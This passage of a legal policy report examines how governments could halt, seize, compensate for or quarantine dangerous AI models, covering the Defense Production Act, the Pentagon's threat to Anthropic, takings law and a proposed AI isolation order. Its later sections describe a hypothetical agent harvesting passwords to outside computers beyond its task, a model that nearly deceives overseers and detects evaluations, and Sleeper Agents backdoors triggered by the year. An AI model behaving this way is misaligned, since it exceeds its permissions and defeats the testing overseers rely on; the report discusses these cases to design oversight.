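These powers help a government get more of something, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run. The Act's tests also fit dangerous models badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president may have to find under Title I that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A dangerous model is not scarce in this sense, and the worry is often that too many people will have it.

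The best argument for using the Act to stop AI development relies on allocation. In October 1942 the War Production Board, using an earlier statute with similar wording, closed the country's non-essential gold mines to free miners and machinery for other work. A president might likewise claim a data centre's chips for defence computing, displacing a training run. But the government would need real work for the chips. If it left them idle, the developer could argue that the order was unrelated to production, and a judge would probably agree. The developer could also move the run to another data centre unless the order covered that one too.

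So far the government has used the Act on AI developers only to ask for information. Biden's 2023 executive order relied on Title VII to make them report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump later rescinded the order. The reports could have given officials some of the evidence they would need to justify an order under another law, but a reporting requirement cannot itself halt development or deployment.

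#### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon considered using the Defense Production Act far more aggressively. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday evening to give way. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt Claude to military needs.

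Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) separately reported the same threats, also citing unnamed people. Anthropic then confirmed the threats in a public statement and called them "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act by that Friday and chose the designation instead. As a result, no court decided what the government could do to an AI company under Title I.

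Rozenshtein thinks the answer would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the government could say it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its product and that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. He considers this contested, though the Act's broad allocation language arguably favours the government. Requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would look much more like demanding a new product. The Act does not clearly require companies to make products they don't already supply, and the regulations normally let them refuse.

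Refusing a valid order is a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The threat alone may also change a company's behaviour.

On this reading, the Act gives the government a better case for removing a developer's restrictions than for halting its model. A president could also use any power added to the Act for the sake of safety to remove such restrictions. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the Pentagon's threat, and Warren accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Grabow (2026), a critic of government intervention in the economy, argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the definition of national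 defence to subsidise industries they favour.

#### When the Act expires

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. A one-sentence amendment moved the date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed the bill containing it on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Congress had already extended the Act once within the past year, from an earlier expiry date of 30 January (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

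Emergency powers under the Act may be unavailable when officials need them, because the Act can lapse. It did so for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority status during a lapse, although existing ones continue.

A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit the priority power to formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill. The limit may not restrain a president much, since he can declare a national emergency.

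### Taking over an AI laboratory

If Congress did pass a law letting the president take over a developer whose model had shown signs of escaping control, the state would acquire the company's offices, its contracts, any chips it owned and the official copy of the weights. The state would not automatically acquire copies held elsewhere. The law would have to ban possession to reach those, as Congress did with fissile material.

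Much of a laboratory's value also lies in its staff, who can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within five days. A government that took over a laboratory could face the same threat from staff who did not want to work for it. It could offer them more money or restrict what secrets they took elsewhere, but the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would make it very hard to force them to stay. If they left, the government might own a model that none of the remaining staff fully understood.

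Compulsory acquisition of an AI model reduces the danger only if the government is more careful with it than the previous owner was. The model would have the same abilities on government computers, and a government that had just paid a great deal for it would be tempted to use it.

If the state only wants to stop a model, an order to stop is cheaper than acquisition and requires much less expertise. Acquisition makes more sense when the state cannot rely on the owner to keep the weights safe, for instance because the company is going bankrupt and its creditors want to sell them. The state might also need the model for defence, for example to find security flaws in hospital software before attackers do.

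### The nationalisation debate

The strongest case for nationalisation starts with the pressure that competition puts on developers to take risks. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose new model makes AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can nearly deceive its overseers, and the company doubts its own safeguards. It uses the model for research anyway, because it fears that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. A single public owner would have no domestic rival to fear, so it could delay using such a model.

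Wasil and colleagues recommend resident inspectors inside AI companies, as in nuclear safety, along with an emergency response unit, regular drills and better protection of model weights. None of their ten main recommendations is a takeover. But if inspectors saw this scenario unfolding, someone would still need the authority to stop the company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a start-up should not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and could not protect it from foreign spies. He expected the US government to be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028, though he imagined something closer to a partnership with the laboratories than a seizure.

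Rivalry between governments weakens the argument from competition. Nationalising the American laboratories would end the race between them but not the one with China, and officials might feel more pressure from that race. The US government's atomic monopoly did not slow the arms race. A government project would reduce the pressure to hurry only if it came with some agreement between countries.

Critics also fear that nationalisation would concentrate power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that combining the leading projects would be a mistake, mainly for this reason. As long as several companies own frontier models, one of them can refuse a government request and a court can hear the dispute. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic happened because the company could say no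 to mass surveillance, and if the government had owned Claude, there would have been no company to refuse. Supporters of nationalisation can answer that private executives are not accountable to voters either, but that is an argument for legal limits on both. Congress would need to write the limits on a government project before it began.

Doubts about the state's competence are easier to answer, at least in part. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its plants but hired companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide to operate them. An AI commission could do the same and leave most engineers with their existing employer. Safety would be harder to ensure. A state that owned the only frontier laboratory would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics accused the commission of neglecting regulation, and in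 1974 Congress abolished it and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator.

Banking offers a better example of a fast takeover. On Friday, 10 March 2023, California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. The bank reopened on Monday under government control, and within weeks a private bank had bought most of it. To keep the staff, the FDIC offered them 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay. The FDIC could move quickly because it had a statute written for failing banks and long practice in using it, and because supervisors had been examining the bank for years. An AI agency could get similar knowledge of AI companies from the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues recommend, but Congress would have to pass a similar statute.

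## When the state must pay for a restriction

The US government would have to pay the owners of an AI laboratory if it took the laboratory over, but it would probably owe them nothing if it ordered the laboratory to switch off a model, even if the order cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds the states. But when states restrict conduct or property under their police power, they rarely pay people for complying. Some restrictions are so severe that courts treat them as takings anyway. Lawyers call these regulatory takings and have argued for a century about which restrictions qualify.

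### Destroying property to prevent harm

On 24 December 1849, San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house and shop to stop a fire that was spreading through the city. The owners were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more. They sued Geary personally and won $7,500, but the California Supreme Court overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). It held that a house about to spread the flames was a nuisance, meaning a use of property that harms the neighbours or the public, and that anyone could destroy it in good faith if the necessity was apparent.

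The judges treated this as a natural right belonging to everyone, not as a power of government. A New Jersey court had taken the same view in *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847). The owners could not get payment from the city either, because the California court had already ruled that San Francisco was not liable for a similar demolition, as it recalled in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851). In *Surocco*, however, the court required anyone who destroys a building to clearly show the necessity, and it invited the legislature to arrange for payment.

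When Geary blew up the house, the owners lost little beyond the goods inside, since the fire reached the site within minutes and would have burned the house anyway. A model that is already breaking into hospital networks is a fairly close equivalent, but one that has only failed a safety test is not, because its developer would otherwise go on earning money from it.

Kansas banned the making and sale of alcohol in 1881, though it faced no emergency. Peter Mugler had built his brewery while brewing was legal, and the ban cut its value from about $10,000 to $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because forbidding a use that the legislature has validly declared harmful does not take the property. On this reasoning, a developer could not demand payment merely because its model was legal when it was trained. The reasoning may fit AI less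 well, though, because Mugler could still use his building for something else, and model weights have few other uses.

Virginia went further and let a state official order owners to cut down red cedars infected with cedar rust if they stood within two miles of an orchard. Cedar rust is a fungus that spends part of its life on red cedars, which it doesn't harm, and part on apple trees, whose fruit and leaves it ruins. One group of owners received $100 towards the cost of removal and kept the timber, but got nothing for the loss of the standing trees. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the much more valuable apples, since doing nothing would have meant choosing to lose the apples. According to *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel, 2004), many scholars have claimed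 that this argument ended the distinction between public and private in constitutional law.

A government that wants to stop a model before it has done any harm can cite *Miller*. The cedar owners had broken no rule until the state declared their trees a nuisance, and the danger was entirely to other people's property. However, the official had to investigate, give written reasons and let the owners appeal to a court before anyone felled a tree. Felling was also the only workable remedy, whereas officials can often restrict a model without deleting it.

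A wartime case is the closest precedent for deleting weights to keep them from foreign spies. In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese troops entered the city. It later paid the oil companies for their fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the army had "destroyed, not appropriated" the terminals. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He argued that the public should bear the loss because the terminals were not a nuisance and the army had sacrificed them to help win the war.

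Douglas's objection would apply strongly to a developer whose weights were harmless while it held them. The majority also stressed the fortunes of war and said that courts must judge each case on its facts, so a judge might refuse to extend the ruling to peacetime espionage.

### The modern tests

The older cases depended on whether a restriction prevented harm or secured a public benefit. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that this difference is often "in the eye of the beholder". One person might say that a ban on beach houses prevents damage to the coast, and another that it gives the public a nature reserve. Courts now rely more on how the restriction affects the owner.

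The government nearly always has to pay when it takes possession of property or lets other people occupy it, however good its reasons. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a scheme to support raisin prices was a taking because it made growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Court also held that the rule covers movable goods as well as land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it applied the rule to a California regulation that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A developer might cite *Cedar Point* against resident safety inspectors. But the Court exempted reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit, so Congress could probably avoid the problem by licensing developers.

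A restriction can also be a taking if it removes all of a property's value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina before the state banned building on them, and a trial court found that the ban made them worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state must pay when a regulation deprives land of all economically beneficial use, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade that use. For example, the Court said, the state would not have to pay the owner of a nuclear power station if it ordered the plant removed because it sat on an earthquake fault. The Court also preserved the old rule that the state need not pay for property destroyed to stop fires and other grave threats.

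The total-loss rule may not cover AI models. The Court distinguished land from other property, whose owners should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, as when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers. If a court did apply the rule to a model, the government would need the nuisance exception to avoid paying. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a legislature cannot qualify just by declaring a use harmful, because any competent staff could write such a declaration. The government would have to show that existing law already prohibited what the model was doing. It could do this easily if the model was breaking into other people's computers, but much less easily if the model might help somebody design a pathogen.

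Under *Lucas*, new knowledge can turn a use that was once lawful into a nuisance, which would help a government that discovers a danger after a model's release. But the case also helps the developer if rivals may go on selling similar models, because that suggests the law did not forbid the use.

Most restrictions cause less than a total loss, and courts judge them by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

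- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the restriction interferes with reasonable expectations on which the owner based an investment;
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary rule that adjusts burdens across the public.

New York refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the company could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Owners rarely win under the test the Court applied.

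Temporary bans normally get the same treatment. A planning agency halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied the *Penn Central* factors and refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

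### Are model weights property?

A developer has to own something before the government can take it. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection available to AI companies. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents protect specific inventions, but progress in AI comes largely from better data, more computing and know-how.

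The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health and safety data it needed to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use the data when it assessed rivals' products and to publish some of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that disclosing it, or letting others use it, destroys the owner's right. But Monsanto had a possible claim only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep earlier or later data secret.

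Weights that a developer keeps confidential would very likely qualify as property under *Monsanto*. Publishing them would end the trade secret and the property right that depends on it, so an open-weight developer could hardly claim that an order to remove its download page had taken a trade secret. If officials copied confidential weights and let a competitor use them, the state would probably have to pay, even though the developer still had its own copy. Government testers who examined the weights and kept them secret would not reduce the developer's advantage over its rivals.

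Trade secret law helps a developer much less when it has to suspend its model, because the weights remain secret. Under the ruling, officials could also reduce a developer's sales without paying compensation. If they published a test showing that a model helped users build weapons and customers left, the developer would have no claim for the loss, because those customers were not paying for the secret.

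Congress could reduce future claims by stating in a licensing law that officials may suspend a dangerous model without payment. A developer that launched a model afterwards could not easily argue that a suspension had upset its expectations. Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged in *Lucas* that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because property then tends to become whatever courts say it is. Musser adds that some scholars consider it unconstitutional to make a company give up property rights in return for a licence.

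Elon Musk's company xAI is using the Takings Clause to fight a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. Musser found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. Even in that case, the two judges in the majority disagreed about whether the total-loss rule applies beyond land.

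### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a model earns $20 million a day and its developer expects to sell it for a year, for total revenue of $7.3 billion. Just after launch, the government could suspend the model for 18 days, order the developer to delete it, or take the weights for its own use.

| Order | Revenue lost | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| 18-day suspension | $360 million, about 5% of the total | No payment |
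| Deletion of all copies | $7.3 billion | Uncertain; no payment if officials can show a grave and immediate danger |
| Transfer to the state, with the developer barred from further use | $7.3 billion | Payment of the model's market value |

The developer would have a weak claim to compensation for the suspension under *Penn Central*. It loses only a small share of expected revenue and keeps its weights, and the government gains nothing it can use. Even the 5% figure overstates the harm, because the developer spends less on computing while the model is offline.

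A longer suspension would be harder to defend. Six months would cost the developer about half the expected revenue, and a pause as long as the one at Lake Tahoe would outlast the model's commercial life. Unlike land, a frontier model may be obsolete when a moratorium ends, so the developer could argue that a suspension of a year or more was a total loss. An 18-day order is far too short to support that argument.

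Deletion is the least settled case. *Miller* and *Caltex* favour the government if the danger is real, as does the fact that nobody has taken possession of the weights. The developer would reply that the owners of eagle feathers could at least keep them. Much would also depend on what the court compared the loss with. If the developer earns another $20 billion a year from other products, it has lost 100% of the model but only about 27% of its revenue. The Supreme Court admitted in *Lucas* that its decisions on this point were inconsistent.

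A dispute over firearms shows what could happen if a deletion order turned out to be mistaken. In 2018 federal regulators classified bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire rapidly, as machine guns, so owners had to destroy them or hand them over. A federal appeals court refused compensation in 2021. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the regulators had misread the statute.

A transfer to the state would almost certainly require payment under *Horne*, but probably well below $7.3 billion. A buyer would subtract the cost of running the model and consider whether anyone could lawfully sell access to it. If existing law already prohibited such sales, the weights might have little market value. Their usefulness to the military would not raise the compensation, which depends on the owner's loss. A court setting compensation would probably ignore a ban that officials had issued just to lower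 the price.

The government could not avoid paying compensation by taking shares instead. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making AI companies hand over half their stock because, he said, they had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in Reason (2026) that this would violate the Takings Clause, and the Cato Institute added that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem. A forced sale is easier to defend because the buyer pays the owner. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell TikTok or face a ban. TikTok claimed that the law was an uncompensated taking, but a federal appeals court disagreed, partly because the company still had valuable assets to sell.

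Customers would fare worse than the developer. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a buyer lost a profitable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court awarded the buyer nothing. A company that had built its product on a suspended model would probably get nothing from the government either.

A right to payment also doesn't delay an order. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Monsanto* that compensation may come afterwards, so a developer normally cannot block a lawful taking just because the government has not yet paid. It has to sue for the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which can take years. This kind of claim also covers only lawful orders, so a developer that persuades a court to set aside an unlawful one usually cannot recover what it lost in the meantime. In the example, an unlawful 18-day suspension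 could cost the developer $360 million with no compensation.

### The European fair-balance test

European human rights law leaves more room for partial payment than US law does. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state, an interference with property must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. Taking property without paying a sum reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. When a state only controls how an owner uses property, payment is one of several factors in that balance. The 18-day suspension would probably be lawful without compensation, as in the United States. A European court could decide that a deletion required some payment, but less than full market value.

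The Convention can also permit very low compensation. Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008 and valued its shares as if the state had withdrawn all support, which made them worth nothing. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. A government taking over a model too dangerous to sell might similarly argue that it owes the owner little or nothing.

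### Should governments pay developers anyway?

Legislatures can pay more than a constitution requires, as many do when officials destroy a farmer's livestock. The main practical reason to do the same for AI is to encourage disclosure, since officials rely heavily on what developers tell them. A developer that expects to lose $20 million a day after reporting a dangerous result has a reason to report late or avoid running the test, and compensation would weaken that reason.

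Supporters also say that having to pay compensation makes the state more careful. An agency that had to find $360 million might check whether it could block a few risky uses instead of suspending the whole model. This argument is weaker in the United States, where federal takings awards normally come from a general Treasury fund, so the officials who sign the order hardly notice the cost unless Congress charges it to their agency.

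Opponents answer that compensation would reward companies for making hazards. A developer that keeps the profits from a safe model and is compensated for a dangerous one has free insurance, so it has less reason to spend money on safeguards. It might rush a possibly unsafe model to market, knowing that the government would cover the loss. Unlike the cedar owners, who had no part in creating cedar rust, an AI developer chooses what to train and when to release it.

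Fear of a large bill may also delay urgent action. In *Caltex*, the Supreme Court recalled an old story about the Lord Mayor of London, who refused to pull down forty wooden houses during the fire of 1666 because he was afraid of being liable for trespass, and half the city burned. The story is better evidence for protecting officials from personal lawsuits than for refusing to compensate owners from public funds. Still, an official deciding whether to delete a model worth billions might hesitate if the government had to pay for it.

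A limited compensation scheme could meet some of these objections. Congress could promise to cover a developer's unavoidable costs during a suspension, such as wages and data-centre rent, but not its lost profits, and only if the developer had reported the danger promptly. The developer would then have less to fear from reporting but would still lose money if its model was unsafe. Congress could also pay more when an order turned out to be mistaken, but officials might then keep a bad order in force to avoid admitting the error. An independent arbitrator should therefore decide whether an order was mistaken. Musser recommends building a claims procedure into AI laws in any case, because courts are less likely to strike down a statute that gives companies a way to claim compensation.

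## Quarantine-style orders

An official who suspects a model is dangerous, but cannot yet prove it, has good reason not to delete it, because deletion would be permanent and might be a mistake. Public health law addresses similar uncertainty with a milder order, quarantine, which separates people who may have caught a disease from everyone else until it is clear whether they have it. The federal rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Interstate Quarantine*, use "quarantine" only for people who have been exposed but are not yet ill, and "isolation" for people officials believe are infected.

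Officials can quarantine a person on suspicion, without showing that the person has harmed anybody or broken a rule. The disease's incubation period limits how long they can hold someone. It runs from exposure to the latest date on which symptoms could reasonably appear, and a person who is still healthy on that date goes home. Punishment, by contrast, requires proof of an offence, and its length depends on how serious the offence was. A product recall requires a finding that the product is defective, and it ends when someone has repaired or replaced the product. Destruction is permanent, so nothing can be released later.

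### How a federal quarantine works

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 lets federal health officials make rules to stop diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines. The measures Congress listed include inspection, fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected animals or articles (U.S. Code, *Regulations to control communicable diseases*, 2018). Officials may detain people only for diseases the president has named in an executive order, such as cholera, plague and smallpox. State quarantine laws stay in force unless they conflict with a federal measure.

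The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues federal orders, in five steps:

1. **Finding.** The CDC needs "specific articulable facts" that point to exposure, such as contact with a patient. For someone already in the country, it must also find a risk of spread between states. If the person is not yet infectious, the disease must be one likely to cause a public health emergency.
2. **Order.** Within 72 hours of taking the person into custody, the CDC serves a signed order that explains the facts behind it. No court has to approve the order first, though the person can challenge it in court.
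3. **Reassessment.** Within another 72 hours, a different official looks at the evidence again and considers whether something less restrictive would protect the public.
4. **Medical review.** The person can then ask for a review by a medical professional and submit evidence. The reviewer may work for the CDC but cannot be the official who issued the order.
5. **Decision.** The reviewer only makes a recommendation. The agency decides whether to continue the order, and after that the person needs significant new evidence to ask again.

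The federal government hardly ever uses this power. WUSF's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it issued its first mandatory quarantine order since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the second in about half a century. An outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, had killed three people from the cruise ship MV Hondius. Eighteen American passengers went to a quarantine unit in Nebraska, at first voluntarily. One of them, Angela Perryman, felt well and wanted to finish her monitoring in Florida. On 18 May the CDC ordered her and another passenger to stay until the end of the month.

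The incubation period was well documented. The CDC's *Interim Guidance for Public Health Assessment and Management* (2026) put it at 4 to 42 days, with a median of 18, so health officers monitored everyone for 42 days. Laboratory tests could not replace monitoring, because even a patient with symptoms might test negative during the first 72 hours. The guidance allowed passengers to spend the 42 days at home if the local health department checked on them daily.

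Federal officials nevertheless insisted that anyone who went home needed daily visits and round-the-clock surveillance. Florida offered one temperature and symptom check a day. A CDC doctor, Michael Bell, reviewed the case, heard experts agree that Florida's offer was reasonable, and recommended that Perryman go home. KSAT's *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* (2026) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered her to stay anyway on 15 June, day 36 of 42.

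Kennedy's department defended the decision by citing a 40% fatality rate and the lack of proper home monitoring. The public health lawyer Lawrence Gostin, who helped draft the federal rules, told reporters in May that the evidence for the first order was very strong. In June he objected that Kennedy had reviewed his own order and overturned the medical finding without giving reasons (Straight Arrow News' *Woman exposed to hantavirus wants to go home*). Perryman left on 21 June. According to ABC News' *Quarantine comes to an end* (2026), neither she nor the seven passengers who had stayed voluntarily were reported to have fallen ill.

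Many people in quarantine turn out to be healthy, so Perryman's good health doesn't prove that the order was wrong. The more serious problem is that a politician could ignore the reviewer, who had found a less restrictive measure that would work. Her release also depended on Florida, which she did not control. Under a similar AI law, a cabinet secretary could keep a developer's model offline even after independent testers had cleared it.

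### State powers

States can order quarantines under their police power. The leading case on how far that power goes is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), although it concerned vaccination. During a smallpox outbreak in Cambridge, the city's health board ordered adults to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic and that judges should normally leave the choice of method to the authorities. But he said courts should intervene if a measure has no real connection to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights.

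Courts have stopped quarantines that were discriminatory or unnecessary. In 1900 San Francisco closed off Chinatown because of suspected plague. A federal court ended the quarantine in *Jew Ho v. Williamson* because the city enforced it only against Chinese residents and confining thousands of people together was likely to spread the plague. In 2014 Maine wanted to confine Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone, to her home. She had no symptoms, and people with Ebola are not infectious before symptoms appear, so a judge ordered monitoring instead.

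A state that isolated an AI model could rely on *Jacobson* for some freedom to choose its precautions, but that freedom may be limited. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked New York's pandemic limits on religious services without giving officials the deference that Justice Harlan gave them in *Jacobson*.

### Attempts to stretch the power

During the pandemic, the CDC used section 361 for measures well beyond quarantine. It banned landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants, on the theory that evicted people would move in with others and spread the virus. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs* (2021), six justices let a ruling against the ban take effect. They thought it "strains credulity" to find such a power in section 361, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass'n of Realtors v. Department of Health* (2021)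 recounts. The measures Congress had listed, such as fumigation, act on the disease itself, whereas an eviction spreads it only if the tenant moves and then infects somebody. The majority asked whether the CDC could also make shops deliver free groceries to the sick. Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented, considering the ban narrow and within the statute.

The cruise-ship litigation concerned an order much closer to quarantine. The CDC stopped all cruises in March 2020. That autumn it replaced the ban with a four-phase plan that required ships to test their precautions on simulated voyages before carrying passengers again. By July 2021 it had approved only five of the 65 ships that sail from Florida, according to the state's court filing, which SCOTUSblog cites. Florida had sued, and in June Judge Steven Merryday blocked enforcement against ships using the state's ports. He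 found that the plan exceeded the CDC's authority and that the agency had failed to consider vaccination and less restrictive options (Network for Public Health Law's *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al*). He accepted that officials had long detained individual ships but found no precedent for holding a whole fleet for more than a year. An appeals court suspended his ruling but let it take effect a few days later.

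After these decisions, officials could not sensibly use section 361 against an AI model. They might call a model a source of infection if it helped users design a virus, but somebody would still have to build and release the virus, so the link to disease is even less direct than it was for evictions. Congress would have to write a separate statute.

### Animals

The Animal Health Protection Act of 2002 may be a better pattern for that statute because it deals with property. It lets the Secretary of Agriculture hold, quarantine, treat or destroy animals that may carry a livestock disease. In an extraordinary emergency, the Secretary can also act within a single state if the state's measures are inadequate. The government pays market value for animals it orders destroyed.

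The payment rules encourage early reporting. The department does not pay for birds that bird flu has already killed, so a farmer who waits gets less. It also doesn't cover income lost while the barns are empty. Since the end of 2024, a poultry farm that has had one outbreak must pass an audit of its precautions before restocking to be eligible for payment for another. An AI law could similarly refuse payment to developers who don't fix known weaknesses.

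The Act is less useful for deciding when destruction is justified. Officials usually cull an entire flock after confirming bird flu because the birds infect each other quickly and a hatchery can supply more. A frontier model takes months and a great deal of money to replace. A sealed model also doesn't infect anything, so officials have time to examine it before deciding whether to destroy it.

### An isolation order for AI

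In a hypothetical case, a developer's engineers discover that an AI agent has collected passwords to outside computers that had nothing to do with its task. Nobody has been harmed, and the engineers cannot explain the behaviour. If Congress had passed a quarantine law for AI, the order might go as follows:

1. **Suspend outside access.** The developer stops serving the model to customers. Hospitals and other critical users get a few hours to switch to an older model, in the way that the 737 MAX order let aircraft finish their flights.
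2. **Cut network connections.** Engineers disconnect the machines running the model from the internet and from the company's other systems. They also cancel every password the agents hold, since a copied password works from any machine.
3. **Preserve the weights and logs.** The developer seals the weights and records a digital fingerprint of the file, so that inspectors can tell later whether anyone has altered it. It also saves the logs of what the agents did. This has to start along with the first step, because switching off an agent may erase its working memory.
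4. **Test.** Independent testers run the model on isolated machines and try to reproduce the behaviour. Other investigators search the outside computers for anything the agent left there.
5. **Release, restrict or retire.** If the testers find an innocent cause, such as a badly written instruction, the model returns to service once the developer has fixed it. If they find a manageable danger, the model returns with fewer tools or fewer users. Otherwise the developer retires it. Retirement can mean keeping the weights sealed, which lets researchers study them and lets officials correct a mistake.

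The middle option corresponds to conditional release in the federal quarantine rules. A person under conditional release goes home but stays under supervision, for instance through video calls or a wearable tracker. A model under conditional release could serve a few vetted customers while the developer records everything the model does.

Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that can find flaws in the software containing it and also suggests improvements to that software, some of which its developers don't fully understand. Testers should therefore use containment software that the model had no part in writing. If possible, they should also test the model where it already is, because moving the weights creates another copy to protect. They need to have the isolated machines ready in advance, just as the Nebraska unit existed before the Hondius sailed.

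Much of the procedure could come from the quarantine rules, including the written statement of facts, the reassessment within 72 hours and the duty to consider milder measures. Perryman's case suggests one change, making the reviewer's finding binding unless a court overturns it. Legislators would also have to raise the penalties. Under the quarantine rules, an organisation that breaks an order without causing a death pays at most $200,000 per event, which a model earning $20 million a day would bring in within fifteen minutes.

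### Waiting and testing

Passengers from the Hondius became safer to release with every day they stayed healthy. Model weights do not change in storage, so a model is as dangerous after 42 days on a sealed drive as it was on the first day, even if investigators have learned more about it. The computers that the model has already reached may have something like an incubation period, because hidden code or a stolen password can go unused for months. That could justify watching those computers for a fixed time, but it doesn't justify holding the model.

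AI systems have no incubation period on which to base the length of a quarantine-style order, so the order would need a different time limit. Congress could set a deadline, such as 14 days, and allow an extension only if officials name the remaining tests and explain why they couldn't finish them sooner. Any deadline would be somewhat arbitrary, but an order without one could continue for months, as the cruise restrictions did.

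The release test is a much bigger problem because a model, unlike a virus, might behave differently when it is being tested. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the model can recognise when it is being evaluated. Experiments suggest the worry has some basis. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

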